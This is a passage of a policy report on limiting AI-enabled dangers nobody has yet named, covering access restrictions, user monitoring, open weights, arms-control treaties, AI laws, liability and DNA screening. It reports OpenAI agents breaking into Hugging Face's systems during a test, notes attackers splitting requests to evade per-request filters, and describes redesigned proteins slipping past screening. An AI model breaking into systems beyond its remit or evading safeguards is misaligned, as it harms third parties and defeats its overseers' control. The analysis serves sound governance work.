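Limiting access could become more important because dangers are getting harder to rule out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that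 it is safe.

OpenAI's doubt, however, was about a named capability, and it had defined the Critical threshold in advance, so its researchers knew what would resolve the question. Nobody can rule out that a model will help someone build a technology that no one has thought of yet. A rule that restricted a model until its developer could do so would restrict every capable model forever, which few people would accept. A more practical rule might restrict access for a fixed period whenever a model's general scientific ability rises sharply. The developer would use that period for open-ended testing, then widen access unless it found something specific. Such a rule would only delay the risk, since finding nothing in two months is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

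#### Pauses in training and release

Pausing training has similar strengths and limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It paused larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

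A training pause delays every capability the model would have gained, including those nobody has thought of. A release pause keeps all of the model's capabilities from outside users while it lasts. In this sense both are threat-agnostic. But OpenAI restarted training after it met new requirements for isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment, all of which addressed the problem it had just seen. These measures may prevent another break-in by an agent, but they do little to stop an honest user from building a dangerous tool with the finished model.

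A pause also helps only if someone uses the time. OpenAI's engineers had a specific repair to make during the two weeks. With a danger that nobody has named, engineers would instead have to search for the problem, and no one can say when they would have searched long enough.

### Watching what users do

Providers can also keep access open and look for suspicious behaviour, which differs from using a classifier to check each request for a forbidden topic. A question about network security is usually harmless, but a user deserves attention, whatever they ask about, if they are using one of hundreds of linked accounts, have given a false identity and have repeatedly tried to get past a refusal.

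Anthropic and OpenAI already use some evidence of this kind. OpenAI sets stricter limits on accounts that it assesses as higher risk and examines more of their past conversations together. Anthropic monitors for distillation, in which someone collects large numbers of a model's answers and uses them to train another model to imitate it. Distillation follows a similar pattern whether the answers are about law or chemistry, and Anthropic has found that it often involves thousands of fake accounts. A provider can therefore sometimes detect hostile conduct without knowing what the person intends to build.

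Misuse reports show that monitoring can catch serious attackers, though often late. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic detected the campaign, investigated it for ten days and closed the accounts. The attackers had split their work into requests that looked harmless individually, so a filter that examined each request separately was less likely to catch them.

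An earlier case is closer to indirect risk. Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse described a criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic closed the account, but this gave it no control over the copies already sold, which ran without Claude.

Such reports include only people whom the developers caught and chose to write about, so they can't show what share of attackers monitoring finds. They also mostly concern cybercrime, fraud and influence operations, where users try to deceive or rob someone and leave evidence of it. A chemist who is honestly developing a medicine program leaves no such evidence, and someone who secretly plans to misuse the program could behave in exactly the same way until it is finished. Monitoring conduct can therefore work without knowing which technology is dangerous,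 but only when the user has bad intentions and reveals them.

### How long to keep the logs

When a new danger is discovered, a provider can search its records of old conversations for users who received relevant help, then contact the honest ones and investigate the others. This is one of the few ways to respond to a danger that nobody had listed when those conversations took place.

Anthropic requires users of its Fable models to accept 30-day data retention by default. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the stated purpose is to catch new attacks, abuse spread across many requests, and new ways around safeguards. Anthropic also promises to log all human access to the data, not to train models on it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

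Keeping records for 30 days may be enough to reconstruct a cyberattack, but it is short for a newly discovered technology. If the warning that makes a conversation significant is equally likely to come at any time in the following two years, a provider that deletes its records after 30 days would still have only about 4% of the relevant conversations when the warning came. The real delay could be much longer, as it would have been for early work on mirror-image molecules.

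Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to keep no record of their conversations. Under a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring will run on records that customers store themselves, and by default the customers will do any human review. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no retention. A search for a newly discovered danger would miss those customers' earlier conversations. Even with the new system, such a search would presumably depend on how long each customer keeps its records and how willing it is to search them.

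Longer retention would help but would seriously reduce privacy. People ask models about illnesses, legal problems and unpublished research. For earlier Claude models, paying users could opt out of retention, an option that iTnews describes as a requirement for regulated industries. A large archive would attract thieves and governments, and people who know about it may avoid asking legitimate questions. The archive would also be an information hazard, because it could contain details of dangerous technologies that researchers had developed without recognising the danger.

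A provider could reduce these drawbacks by keeping only a short description of each conversation, such as its scientific field and the methods discussed. But whoever designs the descriptions has to guess which details will matter. A record that mentioned "protein chemistry" without saying that the molecules were mirror images would have been of little use after the mirror-life warning. Full encrypted records that staff could open only with outside approval would avoid this problem, but the provider would have to keep everything.

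### Why nobody can recall published weights

All the measures so far depend on the provider controlling the computers on which the model runs. A provider that publishes the weights gives up this control. As NTIA explains, the developer can no longer withdraw access or moderate use, and removing the files from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The company Mistral published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system without a central distributor.

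If the developer of an open-weight model learns of a new danger, it can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one, and someone with bad intentions has good reason to. Zhang notes that users can also train away a model's refusals and switch off any external filters. The developer therefore has to take every useful precaution before release, including against dangers it doesn't yet know about. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data is more durable than refusals, but filtering also requires the developer to choose the dangerous subject in advance.

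Some control may remain over the largest models. NTIA points out that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal requests to take a model down could have some effect. This doesn't help with models small enough to run on a private machine, which are also improving.

#### How far open models lag behind

If open-weight models soon match hosted ones, limiting access to the hosted ones achieves only a delay. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged hosted ones by about four months overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading Chinese models. Zhang, writing in June, cites Epoch AI's older estimate of six months to a year. The estimates may rest on different models and tests, so the difference does not prove that the gap has halved.

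Open models may also lag closed ones by less in the subject that matters than they do on average. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to Zhang. Once gpt-oss was available, restricting the closed model would have done very little to delay access to that kind of help. But models with similar test scores may not do equally well on a long, complicated project.

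Four months is short compared with the 19 months that the US government took to ban federal funding for mirror life. If a hosted model had offered dangerous help at the time of the scientists' warning, and open models had followed four months later, anyone could have downloaded a model that gave the same help during the 15 months before the ban. The delay still gives developers time to study a danger and others time to prepare for it, and unlike a filter, it applies to every capability at once.

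#### Theft and distillation

If someone steals a model's weights, the delay ends immediately. The result is like an open release, except that honest researchers don't benefit and the developer may not know about the theft. In a 2024 RAND report, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and proposed five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states.

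Protecting model weights is among the most useful threat-agnostic measures, because it doesn't require predicting what a thief would build. It is also getting harder, because attackers could eventually use models like GPT-6.2 Astra to attack AI developers. Developers can use these models for defence too, but even one successful theft cannot be undone.

Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, is slower and less complete than stealing the original. The copy may lack some of the original's abilities, but its owner can publish it without adequate safeguards. Anthropic treats this as a safety risk and has blocked one common method of distillation for new API customers. Distillers need large numbers of answers, so ordinary limits on accounts and volume can also slow them down.

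### The case for openness

The risks of open weights have to be weighed against substantial benefits, including independent research. Outside scientists can examine and alter an open model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, and much of the work on filtering and unlearning depends on having the weights. This access matters particularly for unlisted dangers, because a developer's own testers can think of only so many things to try, and thousands of outsiders with different expertise may find a danger the testers would have missed. But they may find it after the release, when the developer can't recall the model, and whoever finds it may not report it.

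Openness may also help defenders. Security researchers can use a shared model to audit software, and hospitals or companies can run it without sending confidential data to anyone. Zhang doubts that these benefits are enough in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to stop every attack, and defenders can't yet trust AI tools in the systems that most need protection. In early polling, experts also leaned towards the view that attackers will have the advantage in the short term. The 10,000 flaws reported under Project Glasswing show that defenders can gain a lot without open weights, but only the organisations that Anthropic had invited gained directly.

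The strongest case for openness is that tiered access gives a few companies and governments the power to decide who may use the most capable systems. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use it, though Anthropic was working with the US government to include foreign partners. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations that would test Astra's cyber features, and the company regards selling defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Outsiders can hardly check whether the companies chose users for safety or for profit, although neither of these facts means that the restrictions are a pretext. Limiting access also gives no protection if the developer itself, or a government with privileged access, builds the dangerous technology.

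In its 2024 report, NTIA weighed these arguments after receiving 332 public comments and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to decide for or against restrictions on open weights. It advised the government to measure the lag between closed and open models and to prepare to act if the risks grew. It also acknowledged that evidence for a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. There would often still be time to act if that model was closed, but it could be too late if it was open.

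Measuring the lag could reduce that problem, because experience with hosted models gives early evidence of what open models will soon make possible. An open-weight developer could hold back its weights until hosted models of similar ability had been in wide use for, say, a year. A year might be long enough to reveal dangerous programs, but probably not a slower danger like mirror life. Smaller developers and independent researchers would bear much of the burden of waiting, and the wait would achieve little if a competitor released a comparable model first.

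## Can rules cover a technology that has not been listed?

Developers can choose to hold back a model's weights for a year, but lawmakers who want to require such precautions have to describe the danger in a text that officials and courts will apply years later. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons avoid having to name every substance in advance by banning a purpose.

### Weapons defined by purpose

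Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The same goes for the ingredients of toxic chemicals. Medicine, industry and research are among the permitted purposes, and the type and quantity of the chemical have to fit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. As OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, a chemical that someone intends as a weapon counts as one whether or not the treaty lists it. (The OPCW is the organisation that implements the treaty.)

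Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, and the treaty doesn't list it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, the criterion is also meant to cover toxic chemicals that people develop in the future.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, works in a similar way. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), governments promise never to develop or keep biological agents, whatever their origin, unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the kind and the amount. The treaty would therefore have prohibited a government from building mirror bacteria as a weapon decades before anyone analysed the danger. But it did not stop scientists from beginning early work on mirror life, because their purposes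 were peaceful.

The criterion can therefore cover a weapon that nobody has thought of yet, as long as it is a toxic chemical or a biological agent and someone intends to do harm with it. The condition about quantities is useful because intentions are hard to prove, and while a few grams of a poison may be for research, a few tonnes probably are not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text published by the Parliament of Canada.

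### The Novichok agents

The Novichok nerve agents tested this combination of a broad ban and narrow lists. Soviet scientists developed them during the Cold War, and Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. But listing a weapon creates an information hazard. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that these governments did not try to have the Novichoks listed because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. The original schedules of 1993 therefore left the Novichoks out.

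In March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That June, a woman in a nearby town sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent, and she later died. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list the nerve agent at the time, but the attack was still a use of chemical weapons under the treaty's general purpose criterion.

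The treaty's members agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1 on 27 November 2019, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). By the time it took effect, 27 months had passed since the Salisbury attack. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

The members had already banned the agents as weapons, so they gained routine checks by scheduling them. A country that runs a facility for making a newly scheduled agent has to describe it to the OPCW, admit inspectors and declare its planned work every year. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) covers these duties. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt. Countries also do not have to declare facilities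 they have already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

Within its field, then, the ban is threat-agnostic, but the routine inspections are threat-specific.

The members tried to make the new entries broad. Two of them describe whole families of molecules, which contain about 300 billion possible structures on a partial count (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). But in August 2020, about ten weeks after the entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that the entries did not cover, although it shared structural features with two of them. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, though he still considers the schedules useful for inspections.

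The general purpose criterion covered that agent too, but it could not guarantee cooperation. Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, which never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia to clarify what had happened. Russia sent a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address their concerns. With broad wording, a government cannot argue that its poison is legal because no schedule lists it, but investigators still need evidence of who used it.

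Kelle also notes that a chemist can compare a molecule with the description of a scheduled family, but most of the officials who oversee the rules are not chemists. Software could make the comparison for them once governments agreed on how to evaluate it, but it could not determine from the structure how the owner intends to use the molecule.

### Catch-all export controls

Export controls also make use of purpose. A government normally lists the goods that need a licence before they can leave the country. A catch-all control extends this requirement to unlisted goods when there is reason to think that someone will use them for a weapon. In the EU, Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 covers unlisted items that may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or to missiles that could carry them, as well as certain military uses. The exporter's duty depends on what it knows:

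- If the authorities have told the exporter that the items are or may be intended for such a use, it needs a licence.
- If the exporter is aware of such an intended use, it has to notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.
- If the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion, it needs a licence only in member states that have chosen to require one.

The first of these duties predates the current regulation and appears in *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009). *NTE 2021/12* (2021), a British government notice to exporters, lists new catch-all controls and cyber-surveillance items among the main changes in the 2021 version. Exporters of unlisted surveillance tools now have similar duties if buyers may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

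Catch-all controls could work reasonably well for some downstream technologies. Suppose the chemist from the opening example sells the finished molecule program to a foreign company, and the authorities warn her or him that the company supplies a weapons programme. The chemist then needs a licence, even if no list mentions such software.

They are much less suited to the conversation in which a language model helped write the program. The provider would have to know, or hear from the authorities, that this user had a weapon in mind, but at that point not even the chemist does. If the chemist lives in the same country as the provider, there may be no export. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, similarly argues that the US rules were written for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas a model produces new information on demand for users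 who may be anonymous.

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, both the EU regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, exempt software that is "generally available to the public". This exemption is sensible for a word processor, but it might also free developers of open-weight models from export controls because they have made their models available to everyone.

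US law has a further catch-all that applies to people's conduct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Americans may not "support" certain weapons programmes, and that support includes making someone else's work easier. An American who used an AI model to support developing a bioweapon would violate export controls, whichever country the model came from. This is broader than a rule about goods, but it still applies only to forbidden end uses, so it doesn't cover honest work on a medicine programme.

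### Hähnel's objections to lists

Hähnel knows that export law has rules for unlisted goods, but he finds their criteria vague and open to manipulation. He has four objections to defining dual use by a list:

1. No list can be complete.
2. It is not always clear why a group of goods is on the list.
3. A list does not rank its entries by ethical significance, so the selection looks arbitrary.
4. Lists are too long and unclear to be practical, and they keep growing.

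Of the objections to lists, only their incompleteness bears directly on unforeseen technologies. The others concern how well people can use a list, and legislators could reduce these problems by publishing their criteria and ranking the entries. Hähnel also concedes that export control seems to need lists. A customs officer who has to decide about a container today cannot analyze its owner's purposes in depth.

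His remedy is to add purpose to the list. An entry for lasers, for example, would specify what the device is for and how someone might divert it, such as from medicine to security monitoring. This resembles the general purpose criterion and has the same weakness. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Williams-Jones, 2026) argues that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the harm that arises as research circulates and other people repurpose it. The chemist's molecule program does harm this way.

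### How the AI laws define danger

Newer laws regulate the developers of advanced AI models directly. The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not list weapons or causes, so it can cover a technology that no legislator thought of. Effects that have not yet occurred must be reasonably foreseeable, but they can be as general as harm to public health.

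Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

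The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and abilities. This comes close to a duty to look for unlisted dangers. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments of this kind in companies' own frameworks. But each company largely runs the search itself, and a company can decline to sign, as Meta did, though it must then comply with the Act in some other way.

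California chose a closed definition. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
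- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The law covers chemical weapons as a category rather than listing specific molecules, so a new chemical weapon would count, but a weapon of an entirely new kind would not, however many people it killed. The clause on cyberattacks also leaves out much of indirect risk, because it applies only to attacks that a model carries out without human oversight. If a model helps a criminal write malicious software and the criminal then runs it, the harm would fall outside the definition even if it exceeded $1 billion.

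New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of the danger, but the amended version closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Definition of the danger | Duty to look for further dangers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Open, by broad types of harm | Implied by the duty to assess systemic risks | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
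| EU Code of Practice | Four fixed risks plus any others the developer identifies | Yes, for signatories | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Closed list of causes, with a minimum level of harm | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |

With a closed list such as California's, a company knows roughly what it has to assess, and a court can decide whether it did so. Under the EU's definition, much depends on how officials interpret "society as a whole", and a cautious company may spend its effort documenting improbable risks. It would also be unfair to fine a developer for failing to assess a danger that nobody had thought of. This is less of a concern if the law punishes only a failure to search, since a company can search properly and still find nothing.

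### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

All these laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than named dangers to define which models they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that lead to systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

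A US export rule from January 2025 used the same threshold. As National Law Review explains, exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations to any country. The government abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Compute is attractive as a basis for a threshold because a developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable in many fields at once. It is also expensive, so a threshold spares small organisations. According to the Centre for Future Generations, some US universities have 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a cluster of 300 would need more than two and a half years to reach the EU's threshold and about 26 years to reach California's.

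The main objection is that compute predicts danger poorly. MegaSyn generated thousands of potential poisons, and it was trained with far less compute than any of these thresholds. A specialised model can be dangerous in one field with a tiny fraction of the compute that a general model needs. In 2023, President Biden tried to allow for this with an executive order that set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

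A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute required for a given ability halved every year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be matched in a little over three years by one trained with about 10<sup>25</sup>, which California's law would not cover. Distillation can pass some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one, and a model that reasons for longer before it answers can solve harder problems without more training. The Centre for Future Generations treats it as an open question whether compute will remain a good indicator of what advanced models can do.

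These objections are strong if a threshold is supposed to measure danger, but weaker if it only selects models for a closer look. The EU's rule is closer to the second, because a developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can designate one below it on other grounds. In California, a state agency will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Neither arrangement shows what a selected model could help people build, so the developer still has to work out what to test.

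### Liability for harm that nobody foresaw

Lawmakers can make developers pay for harm their models cause, without telling them what to look for in advance. In principle this covers any technology, because the danger need only be identified after someone has been harmed. D'Alessandro and colleagues propose a strong product liability regime, in which developers are accountable for damage from "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse" of their models. Courts would consider what a developer had done to reduce the risk. D'Alessandro and colleagues expect the regime to encourage safety research and caution about releasing models.

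The word "foreseeable" is again hard to apply, this time to a technology that nobody has conceived of. But courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen every detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when one of the lamps fell in and caused an explosion. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords held the employer liable.

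By the same reasoning, a developer might be liable for a new nerve agent because poisoning is a familiar kind of harm. This would cover many unlisted technologies, though not obviously a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. The victim of an indirect harm would also have to trace it from the weapon to the specialised program and then to the language model, and persuade a court that the developer was still responsible despite the criminal's role.

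A foreseeability rule can also discourage developers from looking for unusual dangers. If a company investigates such a danger and records it, the danger becomes foreseeable, and plaintiffs may later use the record against the company. Had it never looked, it could claim ignorance, though a court may decide that it should have known.

Strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took reasonable care, would weaken that incentive. The developer would pay whether or not it had looked, so it would do better to find dangers early. But strict liability often requires the harm to be foreseeable too. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped through the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable, even under strict liability, because nobody could have foreseen that type of damage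 when the spills happened.

The EU's 2024 directive on product liability contains a similar limit. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Victims must also show that there was a defect, but a language model that helps a chemist write a good medicine program has worked as it should.

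A legislature could remove these limits and make developers pay for every harm their models contribute to. It would then have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the developer when a chemist, a thief and a weapon maker all played a part. The threat of damages also deters less once the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $20 billion would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $500 billion. A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for harm from every later use, which might end open release even if no legislature had decided to end it.

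### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents may stop a harm from being repeated, though not from happening the first time. The Novichok agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in roughly this way. Some of the treaty's members had known about the agents for decades, but the members acted only after an attack.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so the definition can include an incident involving an unforeseen technology. The incident must directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Signatories of the Code of Practice have between two and fifteen days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

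In California, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, so that part is limited to the same closed list of causes. The definition also covers stolen weights and loss of control that lead to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Members of the public can also submit reports, which may help when a developer has not noticed a problem or prefers to ignore it.

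All these duties depend on someone connecting the harm to the model. If a criminal used a program that a chemist had written two years earlier with a model's help, investigators might find the program but never learn that a model helped write it. The provider may have deleted the conversation by then. Reporting therefore works better for direct risks, such as a break-in by an AI agent, than for indirect ones.

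The duties also begin too late for a danger like mirror life, where the first incident might be irreversible. For such dangers, the duty would have to cover discoveries. A developer whose model had revealed a plausible new route to mass harm would report it confidentially to a government office before anyone got hurt. The office would need specialists who could judge the report and enough security to keep it secret. It would also receive many false alarms, but spending a specialist's afternoon on a report is worthwhile if it can reveal a real danger a year earlier.

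### Review by ethics committees

Research institutions can also intervene before a technology exists. AI is difficult to govern once it has spread, so *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis, 2025) recommends early risk assessments, checklists and pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they start. Research ethics committees would examine how AI projects could be misused, in a process modelled partly on the review of medical research.

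Early review takes place when a project is still easy to change. A committee can also ask open questions, such as what a stranger could do with the finished program. In the molecule example, a committee member might have asked what would happen if someone reversed the program's penalty for toxicity. MegaSyn's developers thought of this only after an outsider's question prompted them. A checklist can include only the dangers its authors know about, unless they leave room for open questions.

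However, the medical model needs considerable changes. Medical committees exist mainly to protect study participants. Under US federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks of the research. A committee following this rule would have to ignore indirect risk, and a software project may have no human participants to protect.

Experience with dual-use review is also thin. *Oversight of Dual-Use Research*, a survey of national ethics committees, found that they had helped to guide policy or assess risks in only a limited number of countries. Institutions have started to adapt. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham, Giubilini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University of Oxford reviewed its procedures for AI research. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls ethics committees one of the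 main ways many companies and universities assess ethical risks, so improving the questions these committees ask could affect a large number of projects.

It is less clear how much blame a committee or researcher should bear for a danger they missed. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research* (2021) warns against leaving responsibility to ethics committees alone, and notes that almost all research could count as dual-use because its harms are hard to predict. According to *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* (2025), researchers and committees must use due diligence to predict and reduce misuse. If they do and someone still misuses the work, the only responsibility they have left is to feel "agent regret", the regret of a person who helped cause a harm without being at fault.

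That standard is fair to the people involved, but it overlooks how a committee could still use the files it has kept. Those files record who planned to build what, so when someone identifies a new danger, the committee can search them for projects that now look risky and call the researchers.

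## Which protections outside the model work against unforeseen technologies?

Ethics committees, laws and filters mostly act on the people who develop a technology. Other protections apply later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical object or use it on people. These later protections don't depend on which model gave the advice or whether its user was honest.

### Physical steps as control points

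Making a chemical or biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice. For biological agents, D'Alessandro and colleagues say the two main barriers are the technical competence to synthesise DNA and the security measures that flag dangerous agents. They expect language models to lower the first barrier by giving users personal guidance, and specialised AI tools to weaken the second. Few novices completed the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, so skill probably still matters, but a patient group can recruit someone who has it.

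Governments can most easily control a material that a weapon requires and that hardly anyone needs for other purposes. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* credits this bottleneck with making nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable, although enforcement also took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a bomb needing less and less uranium until inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

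Synthetic DNA is harder to control than enriched uranium but easier to control than soil. Many scientists buy it for legitimate work, but usually from specialised companies, and each order specifies the exact sequence. Many different biological agents would require it, including some that nobody has designed yet. Controlling it would not cover all of biology, since scientists can also alter DNA without synthesising it. Dangerous software requires no comparable material, only a computer.

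### How DNA screening works

Customers order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as text, and the supplier makes the molecule. A careful supplier first runs the text through software that compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", mostly taken from known pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is on the list, the software flags the order. According to Gammack in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, companies like his then look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

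Ideally, screening would establish that an order is harmless, but *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that in practice it can only rule out known sequences of concern and their close variants. Screening also flags some harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism. Customer checks are a separate safeguard that does not require anyone to recognise the sequence. But they have the same weakness as vetting model users, since an honest scientist with a dangerous project would pass.

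### AI-redesigned proteins and the repair of the screening tools

Researchers at Microsoft and several screening and DNA companies tested how well existing screening tools detect dangerous sequences that don't resemble those on the list. Much of the DNA that customers order encodes proteins, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Design software can propose a protein with a similar shape but a very different sequence. The team used such software to redesign known proteins of concern and ran the results through the screening tools.

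Screening tools missed thousands of the redesigned versions, though some tools caught more of them than others, according to the team's page for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the developers updated their software, the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work like the originals. The researchers used computer predictions to identify those versions, so 97% is not a detection rate for proteins shown to be harmful.

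The team had a large advantage in repairing the tools because it knew which proteins it had started from. The redesigned versions were unlisted, but they were disguised copies of listed proteins. Nobody could have repaired the tools this way for a protein that harms people by a mechanism no one has described. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that predicting which new synthetic proteins could become a concern is a significant future challenge.

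In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), most of them from the same team, gave the four repaired tools a harder test. They cut 5,505 sequences, mostly redesigned ones, into short pieces for the tools to screen. Two tools still worked well on pieces of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), although the US framework of 2024 initially required screening only down to 200. The third missed too many dangerous pieces, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Updated versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

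These scores slightly overstate the tools' performance. The researchers tested only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole, so the study measures how much cutting them up reduces detection, not how many redesigned sequences get through overall. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software.

Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by resemblance to fail if design software becomes able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. They believe that current software largely can't do this, and a laboratory study with harmless proteins supports them. Screening could instead predict what a sequence does, but they know of no tool for this that is ready for use. The function of a heavily altered protein may even be impossible to infer from a short piece. Radical Numerics says that its model can identify AI-engineered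 pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire, but such a model still depends on some criterion for what counts as a pathogen.

### What the law requires of DNA suppliers

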